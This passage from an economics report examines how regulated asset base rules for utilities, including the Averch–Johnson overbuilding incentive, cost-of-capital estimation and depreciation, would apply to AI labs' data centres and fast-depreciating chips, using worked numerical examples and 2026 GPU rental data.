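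Competition makes the waste worse in this model. Two labs use up half of the prize, and six use up more than four-fifths. The usual remedies for market power, such as breaking up large firms or helping new ones enter, would therefore intensify the race. A cap on everyone's new capacity would slow the race, but it could also protect the companies that already own the most chips by making it harder for smaller labs to catch up.

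## The regulated asset base and the incentive to overbuild

Real utilities build every year, unlike the hypothetical electricity network used earlier to explain the revenue requirement, which spent $10 billion once. Each new investment adds to the asset base on which a utility earns its return. A company that can raise its profit by spending more may spend too much, and economists have argued for more than sixty years about how often that happens. The same question would arise if a regulator gave AI companies an asset base for their chips and data centres.

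### How the asset base changes each year

Each year new investment adds to the asset base, and depreciation reduces it:

**closing base = opening base + approved investment − depreciation**

One year's closing base is the next year's opening base. Suppose the company with the $10 billion network now spends $0.6 billion a year on new lines. The new lines last 40 years, like the old ones, and start to depreciate the year after the company builds them. The allowed return is still 8%.

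| Year | Opening base ($ billion) | Approved investment | Depreciation | Closing base | Return at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.000 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 10.350 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 10.350 | 0.600 | 0.265 | 10.685 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 10.685 | 0.600 | 0.280 | 11.005 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 12.610 | 0.600 | 0.385 | 12.825 | 1.009 |

By year 10 the return has grown by 26%, even if the network carries no more electricity than it did at the start. American electric utilities were in roughly this position for about twenty years. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes how their sales hardly grew but their profits rose because they kept investing, under rules the magazine sums up as "spend more, make more".

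Inflation complicates the sum. In the United States the base normally stays in the dollars the company originally spent, and the return includes compensation for inflation. The economists Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, point out that a burst of inflation can therefore change a utility's real return a great deal before the next rate case. British regulators usually raise the base with prices each year and pay a lower, real return on it:

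**closing base = opening base × (1 + inflation) + approved investment − depreciation**

With inflation at 2%, a nominal return of 8% equals a real return of about 5.9%, because 1.08 ÷ 1.02 = 1.059. If the network builds nothing new, its customers pay $1.05 billion in depreciation and return in the first year under the American method and $0.855 billion under the British one. In year 40 they pay $0.27 billion and $0.585 billion respectively. Both streams are worth exactly $10 billion to investors whose cost of capital is 8%. The British method spreads the bill more evenly between current and future customers, but investors wait longer for their money and so depend for longer on the regulator keeping its word.

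### What the regulator lets in

A company's spending does not enter the base automatically. Regulators have three ways to keep it out, and most use a combination.

With advance approval, the company proposes a project and a budget, and the regulator accepts, trims or rejects them before work starts. Slaughter and May's *Regulated Asset Base Models*, a law firm's guide to the British system, explains that regulators often do this when they want the company to carry the construction risk and finish on budget. They wait to assess costs that nobody can know beforehand. The company and its customers may also share any difference from the budget. For Britain's new carbon dioxide pipelines, 40% of an overrun goes into the asset base, and so does 60% of any saving. If the budget is £1 billion and the company spends £1.2 billion, £1.08 billion enters the base and investors lose £120 million. If it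 spends £0.8 billion, £0.92 billion enters and they gain £120 million.

A prudence review happens after the company has spent the money. The regulator asks whether the decision was reasonable given what managers knew when they made it, so a sensible project that turned out badly should pass. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, stresses that American commissions can disallow part of a company's audited costs after studying its conduct or comparing it with similar firms. Regulators can make these comparisons because every company in a regulated industry must use the same accounting categories and the same rules for valuing and depreciating assets.

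Under the "used and useful" test, an asset must serve customers before they pay a return on it, so a cancelled power station fails even if the company planned it prudently. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's refusal to charge customers for nuclear plants that two utilities had cancelled. Baumol and Sidak's *The Pig in the Python Revisited* quotes the Court's description of a compromise that Pennsylvania had used in several other instances, in which customers repaid the lost capital over time but paid no return on it.

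That compromise still costs investors a good deal. If customers repay $1 billion in ten instalments of $100 million, paid at the end of each year with no return, and the cost of capital is 8%, the instalments are worth $671 million when the repayment period begins. Investors therefore lose $329 million. They would lose nothing under a pure prudence rule and the full $1 billion under a rule that paid only for working assets.

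The Court presumed that the commission would raise the allowed return to make up for this extra risk. For example, if one asset in ten ends like this and the other nine last 40 years, the nine must earn about 0.4 percentage points more than 8% for investors to break even on average. Customers therefore still pay for some of the failures, through a slightly higher return on the assets that work, but managers have a reason to avoid projects that may never be needed. If the commission applies the test without raising the return, investors face large losses with no matching gains, and the company will be reluctant to build anything risky.

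### Sizewell C and payment during construction

Under the "used and useful" test, investors in a large project can wait a decade or more for their first payment. Regulators have traditionally compensated them by adding the unpaid return to the asset base each year until the project opens. Suppose a plant costs £10 billion, spent in equal amounts at the start of each of ten years, and the return is 8%. When the plant opens, the unpaid return is £5.6 billion and the asset base is £15.6 billion. Customers then pay £1.25 billion in the first year for the return alone.

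Britain is taking a different approach at Sizewell C, a nuclear power station. The Nuclear Energy (Financing) Act 2022 lets the government write an asset base into the plant's generation licence, and investors earn a return during construction. Under this approach, customers in the example would pay £80 million in the first year and £800 million in the tenth, £4.4 billion in all, and the plant would open with an asset base of £10 billion.

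If the return stays at 8%, the two methods are worth the same to investors. The case for paying early is that investors will accept a lower return if they receive money from the start and less of it depends on the last few years of construction. If the return fell from 8% to 7%, customers would pay £3.85 billion during construction and £0.7 billion in the first year of operation. Slaughter and May say that payment during construction also lowered the cost of capital for the Thames Tideway Tunnel, London's new sewer.

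The plant's licence entitles the company to an allowed revenue, but the money will come from electricity sales and a contract with the government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company. The contract covers the difference between those sales and the allowed revenue, so it has to provide the full amount while the plant has no electricity to sell.

Customers who pay during construction, though, are financing a project that may finish late or never. In South Carolina, electricity customers paid higher bills for years towards two reactors at the V. C. Summer site, which the utilities abandoned unfinished in 2017. A regulator who allows payment during construction has largely given up the "used and useful" test for that project, and so must rely more on approving the project in advance and supervising its budget.

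### The Averch–Johnson result

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, economists at the RAND Corporation, published the standard theory of overbuilding in 1962. They imagined a company that uses two things, capital K and labour L. Labour stands for all running costs. The wage is w, the cost of capital is r, and the company's revenue is R. Leaving out depreciation, its profit is

**profit = R − wL − rK**

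The regulator lets the company keep enough revenue, after paying its workers, to earn at most a return s on its capital:

**R − wL ≤ sK**

Assume that s is higher than r and that the company would earn more than s if nobody stopped it. It will then run right up against the limit, so R − wL equals sK. Putting that into the first formula gives

**profit = (s − r) × K**

The company's profit above its cost of capital now depends entirely on how much capital it has. Cutting labour costs does not raise that profit, because the regulator's limit forces the company to pass on every dollar saved in lower prices.

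The full solution maximises profit subject to the limit, using a number λ (lambda) that measures how much profit would rise if the regulator let the company keep one more dollar. This number lies between 0 and 1, because a company with an extra dollar to keep would need less capital to justify its earnings. At the best choice, the last worker brings in exactly the wage w, but the last dollar of capital brings in only

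**r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)**

which is less than r. The ratio of capital's marginal product (the extra output from one more unit) to labour's is therefore

**MPₖ / MPₗ = [r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)] / w < r / w**

Costs are lowest when this ratio equals r/w, so that the last dollar buys the same output whether the company spends it on capital or labour. Under the regulated return, a dollar moved from capital to labour would produce more, but the company doesn't move it because it would lose the s − r that the dollar earns as capital. With r at 8%, s at 10% and λ at 0.5, it behaves as if capital cost 6%. In a real industry, λ would depend on demand and on how easily the company can replace labour with equipment.

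The table shows this effect for a hypothetical utility that can deliver the same service in four ways, from little equipment and many repair crews to a lot of equipment and few crews. The cost of capital is 8%, the allowed return is 10%, and depreciation is again left out.

| Asset base ($ billion) | Running costs ($ billion a year) | True yearly cost, capital at 8% | Customers' bill, return at 10% | Profit above cost of capital |
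|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 1.96 | 2.24 | 0.28 |

A base of $10 billion is the cheapest way to provide the service, but the company prefers $14 billion. The larger base costs customers an extra $0.24 billion a year, of which shareholders get $0.08 billion and the other $0.16 billion is waste. The company stops expanding the base when customers won't pay a higher bill or the regulator won't approve one.

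A utility can profit from building something nobody needs. If it adds $1 billion of unneeded equipment, the allowed return brings in $100 million in the first year. Its investors require $80 million, so the other $20 million is profit above the cost of capital. This annual gain shrinks as the equipment depreciates, but over 40 years it has a present value of about $175 million when the utility spends the money. Customers pay $125 million in the first year, including depreciation.

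Averch and Johnson's company would buy only useful equipment, since it earns the same return as useless equipment and also produces something. But it would replace a transformer that it could have repaired, or build a line where paying a few factories to use less power on hot afternoons would have been cheaper. This waste is harder to catch than useless equipment, because the new line passes the "used and useful" test and each project may look reasonable when a commission reviews it on its own.

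### When the allowed return is no higher than the cost of capital

If s equals r, the profit formula gives zero whatever the company builds. Investors get exactly the return they require, so managers have no financial reason to prefer either the wasteful design or the cheap one. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), a proposal from an advocacy group, would require this equality for American utilities.

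If the allowed return s is below the cost of capital r, every new asset loses money. With s at 6% and r at 8%, a $1 billion asset costs its investors $20 million in the first year, however useful it is. The company will put off whatever investment it legally can and run old equipment until it fails. It must still make some connections under its duty to serve, but new investors have little reason to supply the money.

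A regulator can't observe r directly, so aiming for s = r is harder than it sounds. A common method, the capital asset pricing model, starts from the return on safe government bonds and adds a premium for risk:

**cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium**

Beta measures how strongly the company's shares move with the stock market. With government bonds at 4%, shareholders require a 7% return if beta is 0.6 and the market premium is 5 points, but 10.3% if beta is 0.9 and the premium is 7 points. Experts for the utility and for its customers can each defend their own inputs.

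British regulators have been estimating the cost of capital for decades and still disagree about how to do it. UKRN's *Cost of Capital guidance review consultation* (2026), a joint document from the UK's economic regulators, reopens guidance they issued only in 2023. In March, the panel that heard water companies' appeals over their prices had departed from one of the guidance's recommendations and suggested that regulators look again at how they estimate the return on the stock market as a whole.

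A single return for the whole company may also be the wrong thing to estimate. Helm's *The cost of capital, the regulatory asset base and risk* argues that owning existing assets carries a very different risk from building new ones or running the network, and proposes splitting the return accordingly. Suppose investors require 5% on finished assets, which customers are already committed to paying off, and 10% on a difficult construction project. A uniform 8% return overpays them for the finished assets and underpays them for the project. The company then has a reason to buy up finished assets and avoid the project that customers may need most.

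### Objections to the theory

Averch and Johnson assumed that the regulator holds the company to its allowed return at every moment. Joskow points out that real prices stay fixed, or adjust only partly, between rate cases. Until the next case, the company gets no extra revenue for a new asset. If the company waits one year to put the needless $1 billion asset into prices, the $175 million gain shrinks to about $60 million. With a two-year wait it becomes a loss of about $45 million, and with three years a loss of $140 million.

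But a utility can often time its request for new prices so that the asset comes into service shortly before the decision. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find signs of a slightly different kind of strategic timing, in which utilities go longer between rate cases when the existing return suits them. Each extra year is associated with a 0.14 percentage point larger gap between the allowed return on equity and the yield on government bonds.

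Another difficulty is that, in the strict model, lowering the allowed return s makes the company build more, as long as s stays above the cost of capital r. Suppose, as in the table, that customers will pay at most $2.10 billion. At an allowed return of 10%, the biggest base they will pay for is $12 billion. At 9%, it is $14 billion, and the company builds that much because its 1% margin over the cost of capital earns more on $14 billion than on $12 billion. A regulator who believed this would cut returns either all the way to the cost of capital or not at all.

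Most people who worry about overbuilding reason more simply that a higher return makes investment more attractive and so increases it. That is a reasonable guess when a company is limited by the regulator's patience or the difficulty of getting projects approved, rather than by what customers will pay. The two versions disagree about whether a higher return increases or reduces investment, so evidence can help choose between them.

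Utilities also have reasons to build too little. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite research on market power in transmission, slow permits and regulators who can't see how hard managers are working. A premium on capital might partly offset these, in which case removing it would leave the grid smaller than customers would want.

### What the evidence shows

In the 1970s economists tested the theory on American power stations, which burn a measurable amount of fuel and could be built to use more or less of it. Léon Courville, Robert Spann and Craig Petersen each found signs that regulated companies used too much capital, but William Boyes found none in a paper published in 1976. Most of this early work compared different companies or plants, so a difference in capital could reflect fuel prices, plant age or local demand as easily as regulation. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that later reviewers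 considered the evidence quite weak.

Their own study covers every significant rate case for American investor-owned electricity and gas companies from 1980 to 2022, more than 3,500. They first estimate how far the allowed return on equity, the shareholders' part of the return, exceeds what shareholders require. Their central estimate is 2 to 5 percentage points over roughly the past three decades. The gap is still 0.5 to 2 points under assumptions at the high end of what the industry has used. Allowed returns in the United States were also up to 4 points above those in Britain, where utilities still attracted investors, although the two markets differ in many ways.

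The gap seems to come partly from how allowed returns adjust to government bond yields. When yields rise by a point, the allowed return on equity eventually rises by about half a point. When yields fall, it drops by a similar amount, but more slowly. Yields fell for most of the four decades, so allowed returns lagged behind the decline. Commissions also round to whole numbers surprisingly often, though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

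To test whether the gap leads to more building, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compare the change in each company's gap from one rate case to the next with the change in its assets, controlling for whatever was happening to all utilities in the same month. An extra percentage point on the gap is associated with 3.4% more capital and a 2.6% larger approved asset base in the following case. Running costs show no clear change. The extra capital is most visible in the local distribution grid. Estimates for power stations are larger but too imprecise to rely on.

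Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated the effect of one extra point of return at about 5% in an early draft (2022) and at 2% to 4% in the latest version (2026). They caution that causation could run the other way, since a state might push its utility to invest more and the utility might then need a higher return to raise the money. Some of the capital may also have existed already and moved from another company's books to the utility's. Still, the result fits the simpler idea better than the strict theory, because higher returns went with more capital.

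Overbuilding adds less to bills than the long argument over it would suggest. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost American customers about $7.2 billion a year, within a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. Overbuilding accounts for about $1 billion of that, or about one-seventh. Customers would pay the other $6.2 billion or so even if companies had built nothing extra, because the return on existing assets is too high.

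American Affairs reports more direct evidence that utilities value owning assets. Some large customers have offered to pay for their own connections, or to build the equipment to the utility's specifications and hand it over. Many utilities have opposed this vigorously, sometimes in court. A utility that only wanted its costs covered would have little reason to refuse, but shareholders earn no return on equipment that customers pay for.

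### An asset base for an AI lab

If a government gave a frontier AI lab or a cloud owner a regulated asset base for its data centres, finance would probably get cheaper. If investors want 12% to bear the risk of uncertain demand for AI but would accept 7% with regulated repayment, their first-year return on a $50 billion building programme falls from $6 billion to $3.5 billion. Part of the $2.5 billion difference is a real saving, because a promise of steady payment has value. The rest is risk transferred to whoever guarantees the repayment.

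Somebody has to guarantee the revenue that a regulated asset base allows, and a lab has no captive households to bill. A government could copy Britain's arrangement for carbon dioxide pipelines, in which the Low Carbon Contracts Company tops up user charges if they fall short of the expected amount. For compute, that would leave taxpayers or electricity customers covering the losses if demand for AI were lower than expected.

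Regulators would find it harder to decide what enters the base for a lab than for a power line. An advance approver would have to say how many chips a lab needs before anyone knows how good the next model will be. A prudence reviewer would have to judge whether a failed training run was a reasonable experiment. Labs have no uniform accounts, and outsiders currently have to estimate even how Anthropic's computing bill is split between research and serving customers.

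The Averch–Johnson bias would also discourage research into computing efficiency, the part of a lab's business that most affects how much compute AI needs. A lab can improve its models by buying more chips or by paying researchers to find methods that need fewer of them. Under an asset base, the lab would earn a return on the chips but would only recover the salaries, without a markup. A researcher who halves the computing needed for a task may shrink the base on which the lab earns its profit. A lab like Anthropic would also have reason to buy servers it now rents, which would enlarge its base without increasing the world's supply of chips.

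It is uncertain how much extra building this would cause. If AI companies responded as utilities seem to, each extra percentage point on shareholders' returns would increase their capital by a few percent, which is small compared with the recent growth in their spending. But utilities have mostly served flat demand, and regulators must approve their large projects. A lab racing for customers has more projects it would like to fund, so cheap finance with a public guarantee could matter more than the premium on shareholders' returns. In the model of a spending race, each lab stopped spending when another dollar no longer brought back a dollar in expected winnings. If customers or taxpayers repay that dollar, the limit disappears unless the regulator also caps what the winner can earn.

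A government that wants more capacity might accept all this. Its case would be weak in the United States in 2026, where the big companies are already building on a huge scale without a guarantee. The case would be stronger in a country that private builders have ignored, or after a crash, when investors might refuse to fund even useful data centres. A guarantee on buildings and power equipment would be easier to defend than one on short-lived chips.

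The regulated asset base is a poor tool for a government that wants to restrain building. If the regulator kept a data centre out of the base, the lab would lose the guaranteed return but could still build with private money, as labs do now. Setting the allowed return, s, below the cost of capital, r, would discourage investment inside the regulated business, but a lab without a duty to serve could build elsewhere. The regulator would also have to know r. If r could be anywhere from 9% to 15%, an allowed return of 12% might give the lab a profit of $30 million a year on each billion dollars invested or a loss of the same size, and the regulator could not tell beforehand whether the rule would speed up building or stop it.

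## How compute differs from pipes and wires as an asset

A regulated asset base suits a water main because the same streets will still need water in 40 years and nobody else will have laid a second pipe. An AI data centre only partly fits that description. Its building and power connection stay in place for a long time, but its chips fall behind newer models within a few years, and their owner can sell them, rent them out or ship them to another country. Most of the money goes on equipment, so a regulator who treated the whole site like a water main would misjudge the largest part of the investment.

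### Long-lived sites and short-lived chips

Infrastructure from earlier investment booms often outlasted the companies that paid for it. Princeton CITP notes that railway track laid in the 1880s was still economic in the 1920s, that power plants from the 1920s and 1930s had useful lives of 40 to 50 years, and that much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s still carries traffic.

The substation and power line that serve a data centre are assets of this kind. Estimates of the building's life vary. A 2024 Uptime Institute study, cited in ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, put the typical life of a data centre at 10 to 15 years and the average at 11.3. Cloud companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Amazon and Alphabet depreciate some buildings over up to 40 years. Microsoft raised the life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 in July 2026,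 citing its operating history, CFO Dive reports.

Servers and networking equipment have much shorter useful lives. Alphabet depreciates them over six years, Meta over five and a half for most of its equipment, and Amazon over five or six. Microsoft's range is two to six years, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Microsoft (2026) said in its July results call that roughly two-thirds of that quarter's $41 billion in capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Epoch AI, a research group, gets a lower share from the growth in Microsoft's assets in the second half of 2025, of which computing equipment made up 57% and buildings 39%. That measure largely leaves out spending to replace retired servers.

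Replacing the chips makes them a much larger share of a site's cost over its life. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6.5 billion is equipment and $3.5 billion is the building and power connection. If the building lasts 25 years and the owner replaces the equipment every five years at the same price, the equipment costs $32.5 billion, or 90% of the total.

Chips need replacing mainly because newer ones are better. DSIT (2025), the British government's technology department, estimates that the performance of machine-learning chips has improved by 31% a year. At that rate, a chip bought five years from now will do almost four times the work of one bought today, while a new electricity cable will carry roughly what today's cable carries. If new chips cost no more than old ones, the rent on an old chip should fall by about 24% a year, because customers pay for the work it does.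 New chips tend to cost more, which slows the fall. But they also do more work with the same electricity, so a site with a fixed power supply may have to switch off old chips to free up power for new ones.

Better software can increase the output of installed computing equipment. Microsoft told investors that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since January, partly by getting more out of equipment it already had.

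### Resale, other uses and other countries

AI chips, unlike water mains, have an active second-hand market. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* quotes sale and rental prices for Nvidia chips in several Chinese cities, much as the firm does for copper. When chips are scarce, used ones can sell for more than they cost new. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports that Nvidia's B200 chip was trading at 158% of its launch price in September 2026, about a year after it became widely available.

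After one year of five-year depreciation, a $1 billion batch of B200 chips is valued at $0.8 billion in the asset base, but its owner could sell it for about $1.58 billion. The regulator would have to decide whether the $0.78 billion gain belongs to the owner or to the customers who have been paying for the chips. If the owner could keep the gain, it would have a strong reason to sell, even if its customers still needed the compute.

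Chips also have many uses. The same processor can train a model, answer a bank's customer queries or analyse medical scans. DSIT describes a British model for diagnosing eye disease that researchers trained on 8 to 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. But equipment built for one company's needs is harder for others to use. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that the chips Meta uses to rank advertisements may be worth far less to anybody else.

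A data center's building and power connection are less tied to one customer than a water main is, although they cannot move and few other businesses need hundreds of megawatts in one place. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's guide to financing AI compute, describes lenders in Europe who will finance land with a power supply before any tenant has signed.

Computing work moves between countries more easily than chips do. DSIT says that training can tolerate a delay of more than a tenth of a second between the user and the data centre, so a British lab can train its models abroad. But much health, defence and public-service work has to stay in the country because the data is sensitive. If one government held prices or returns too low, labs could train elsewhere and cloud owners could install new chips there without moving their existing ones.

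Companies can build compute abroad, which limits what one country can do, though moving is not always easy. A data centre needs power, cooling and a grid connection wherever it goes, and these are already scarce in many places. Governments also restrict where advanced chips may go. In September, sellers in Hong Kong were offering machines built on Nvidia's H200 chip on terms that excluded mainland China. A national regulator would therefore have the most control over existing sites and services that must stay local, and the least over new training capacity.

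### The dispute over how long chips last

The yearly depreciation on a server depends on its estimated useful life and on what the company expects to sell it for at the end. Chips that cost $6 billion and have no expected resale value add $2 billion a year to expenses if depreciated over three years, or $1 billion a year over six. A longer estimated life therefore raises reported profit in the early years without changing what the company paid.

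*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the big cloud owners once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years and now do so over five or six. In early 2025, Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions. Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, and expected this to lower its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, according to Deep Quarry. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation significantly.

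In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the industry of depreciating its computing equipment over too many years. He called the practice a common modern fraud and estimated that it would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Some of the replies come from people with a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes his company's chips as durable, productive assets in high demand for rental. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive.

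Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, gives a more detailed defence. An asset's useful life is how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. Expected resale values can also offset the effect of different lives on annual depreciation. Chips that cost $6 billion and sell for $3 billion after three years depreciate by $1 billion a year, as do chips that cost the same and are worthless after six years. Cooper also thinks managers have good reason to be realistic, since they must eventually explain any losses to investors. Amazon recorded about $920 million of extra depreciation and related charges when it retired some equipment early.

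That incentive is fairly weak, because the embarrassment comes years after the higher profits. Cooper concedes that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors. He also thinks early depreciation on AI equipment may be too low, but he blames the accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate the main components of an asset separately, but American rules don't. A company that changes its estimate also corrects only future years. If it spreads $6 billion over six years and discovers after three that the chips will last only five, it has $3 billion left to depreciate over two years. Annual depreciation rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but the profits already reported stay the same.

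Rajgopal separates three questions that people often confuse: whether companies spread the cost over too many years, how much they must spend just to maintain their current position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. The fact that an old chip still works doesn't answer any of them. Its owner has already paid for it, so it may be worth running even if buying it was a mistake.

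For a regulated company, the accounting life of its chips would affect prices as well as reported profit. If the regulator chose six years instead of five, customers would pay less in the early years and more later. Investors should not mind if the return equals their cost of capital and they receive the later payments. Whether they receive them depends on what old chips can earn.

### What older chips rent for

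Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, fell sharply between 2023 and late 2025. Amazon's cloud arm cut its price by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Rents rose in 2026. By April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 prices and attributed the shortage to demand for Anthropic's products, the spread of open models and the money that labs had raised.

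정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives early September rents from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. The changes since January come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also used Ornn's data, and were reported in October in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour, 7 September 2026 | Change from January to October 2026 |
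|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | +35% |
| H200 | $4.56 | +160% |
| B200 | $6.75 | +120% |

Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. Rents on every chip that Andreessen Horowitz tracked were 9% to 143% above what six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. Companies that can't get enough of the newest chips are turning to older ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that demand for open models keeps older chips useful. Andreessen Horowitz and Ornn both stand to gain from a strong market, but the rise in rents is hard to reconcile with Princeton CITP's claim that AI chips last only one to three years.

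Rental prices for compute vary a good deal with how they are measured. In mid-October one index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In December S&P Global Energy began publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips through Platts, its commodity-pricing arm. These cover only short-term rentals so far, and most compute deals are private, as Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* notes. A regulator using market rents as a benchmark would have little evidence on the large contracts that matter most to a lab.

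The shortage may also be easing. In late November SpaceX cut rents on smaller clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis report described in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour, compared with $6.53 in recent transactions. In constant use, those chips would bring in $2.2 billion a year at the lower price and $2.9 billion at the higher.

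So far, rents support the companies' view more than Burry's. But his estimate runs to 2028 and depends most on the years when today's chips will be four to six years old and supply may have caught up with demand.

### Recovering $6 billion as rents fall

The timing of depreciation matters a lot for chips. For example, a company buys $6 billion of chips that last five years and are then worthless, and its investors need an 8% return. Straight-line depreciation is $1.2 billion a year. In year one, the return on $6 billion adds $0.48 billion, so the regulated charge, excluding electricity and other running costs, is $1.68 billion. By year five, only $1.2 billion remains in the asset base, and the charge has fallen to $1.30 billion.

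Suppose also that market rents fall by 30% a year. This is an assumption, and 2026 has so far gone the other way. If R is the rent in year one, it repays the $6 billion with an 8% return when

**R × (1/1.08 + 0.7/1.08² + 0.7²/1.08³ + 0.7³/1.08⁴ + 0.7⁴/1.08⁵) = 6**

The bracket comes to 2.33, so R is $2.57 billion. By year five the rent is down to $0.62 billion.

| Year | Regulated charge, straight-line ($ billion) | Market rent ($ billion) | Lower of the two ($ billion) |
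|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Value today at 8% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.98 |

Either the regulated charge or the market rent would repay the investors in full if the owner could collect it every year. But the regulator stops the owner from charging the market rent in the first two years, and from year three customers refuse to pay the regulated charge because they can rent the same capacity elsewhere for less. The owner therefore collects the lower amount each year. Those payments have a total present value of $4.98 billion, which is about $1.02 billion, or 17%, less than the owner spent. A water company could collect the higher charge in year three because its customers have no other supplier.

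Rents fall in the example because equivalent new chips keep getting cheaper. In year three a competitor can buy the same capacity for $6 billion × 0.7², or $2.94 billion. It needs to earn 43% of that in rent in its first year, or $1.26 billion, which is the market rent in the table. Rogerson shows in *On the Relationship Between Historic Cost, Forward Looking Cost and Long Run Marginal Cost* that a regulated firm whose assets become cheaper to replace breaks even if its price each year equals the long-run cost of supplying one more unit. A simple formula gives that cost.

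To follow the market rent, the regulator would have to allow depreciation of $2.09 billion in year one, then $1.49 billion, $1.07 billion, $0.78 billion and $0.57 billion. Economists call this economic depreciation, because it matches the fall in what the asset can still earn. In *Economic Depreciation and the Regulated Firm under Competition and Technological Change*, Crew and Kleindorfer (1992) showed more generally that a regulated monopoly facing new competitors and better technology, such as a telephone company, must recover its capital early, within a limited "window of opportunity". If the regulator acts too late, the company cannot recover all of its capital, whatever happens next.

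In the example, the regulator has little time to act. If the regulator used straight-line depreciation in year one and then allowed market rents, the owner would still lose $0.83 billion of the $1.02 billion. After two years, the whole loss would be unavoidable. A regulator who first collected evidence about how fast rents were falling would already have caused most of the loss.

Raising the allowed return is a clumsy way to fix this. With straight-line depreciation, the owner would need a return of about 23% in year one to collect the market rent, and the regulator would then have to cut it every year. The British practice of raising the asset base with inflation would make the problem worse, because it moves even more of the payments into later years. A longer accounting life would also make it worse. If the regulator spread the cost over six years and the chips earned nothing after the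 fifth, the loss would grow to $1.36 billion.

Averaging costs over yearly chip purchases doesn't remove the problem. In *Dynamics of Rate-of-Return Regulation*, Nezlobin, Rajan and Reichelstein (2012) study firms that keep investing and find that depreciation rules affect the prices that regulation eventually produces. Suppose a company adds the same capacity each year, retires chips after five years and has just spent $6 billion on the latest batch. Last year's equivalent batch cost $8.6 billion, and the oldest still running cost $25 billion. Straight-line charges on the whole fleet come to $16.4 billion a year, but market rents bring in only $12.9 billion. The regulated price would be 28% too high to compete with a newcomer that owned only new chips.

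All these losses depend on how fast rents fall. If they fell 10% a year, the loss on the original $6 billion would be only about $0.15 billion, because the regulated charge also falls by about 6% a year. If rents rose, as they did for most of 2026, the regulated charge would be below the market price, so labs would queue for cheap compute while the owner looked for ways to sell its chips outside the regulated business. Customers could take the regulated price in a boom and leave in a slump, and no sensible owner would accept those terms unless somebody else guaranteed its revenue.

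### Finding out whose compute it is

Frontier labs often use chips they don't own, unlike the company in the example so far. OpenAI can depend on a data centre that Oracle leases from a property company and equips with servers. A rule that covered only OpenAI's own assets would miss nearly all of that compute.

The companies' accounts give a rough idea of how much investment such a rule could miss. By the end of June 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $1.46 trillion of physical assets on their books and around $2.3 trillion of purchase and lease obligations off their balance sheets, according to a Nikkei Asia report described by Singh in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*. A separate Nikkei study put such hidden debt at almost $1.65 trillion for those four companies and Oracle, so it must use a narrower definition. Oracle's share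 was $273.3 billion, which the study linked to leases for its Stargate data centres with OpenAI.

Accounting choices can also lower a company's reported investment. When Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its buildings to 25 years, more of its future data centre leases became operating leases, or ordinary rentals, instead of finance leases, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* explains. Accountants generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft counts finance leases, but not operating leases, in its capital expenditure. Its forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion, the figure given in an investor post titled *Microsoft*, to about $175 billion, although BTW Media reports that the underlying investment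 plans had not changed. A limit on reported capital spending would have counted about $15 billion less without any reduction in building.

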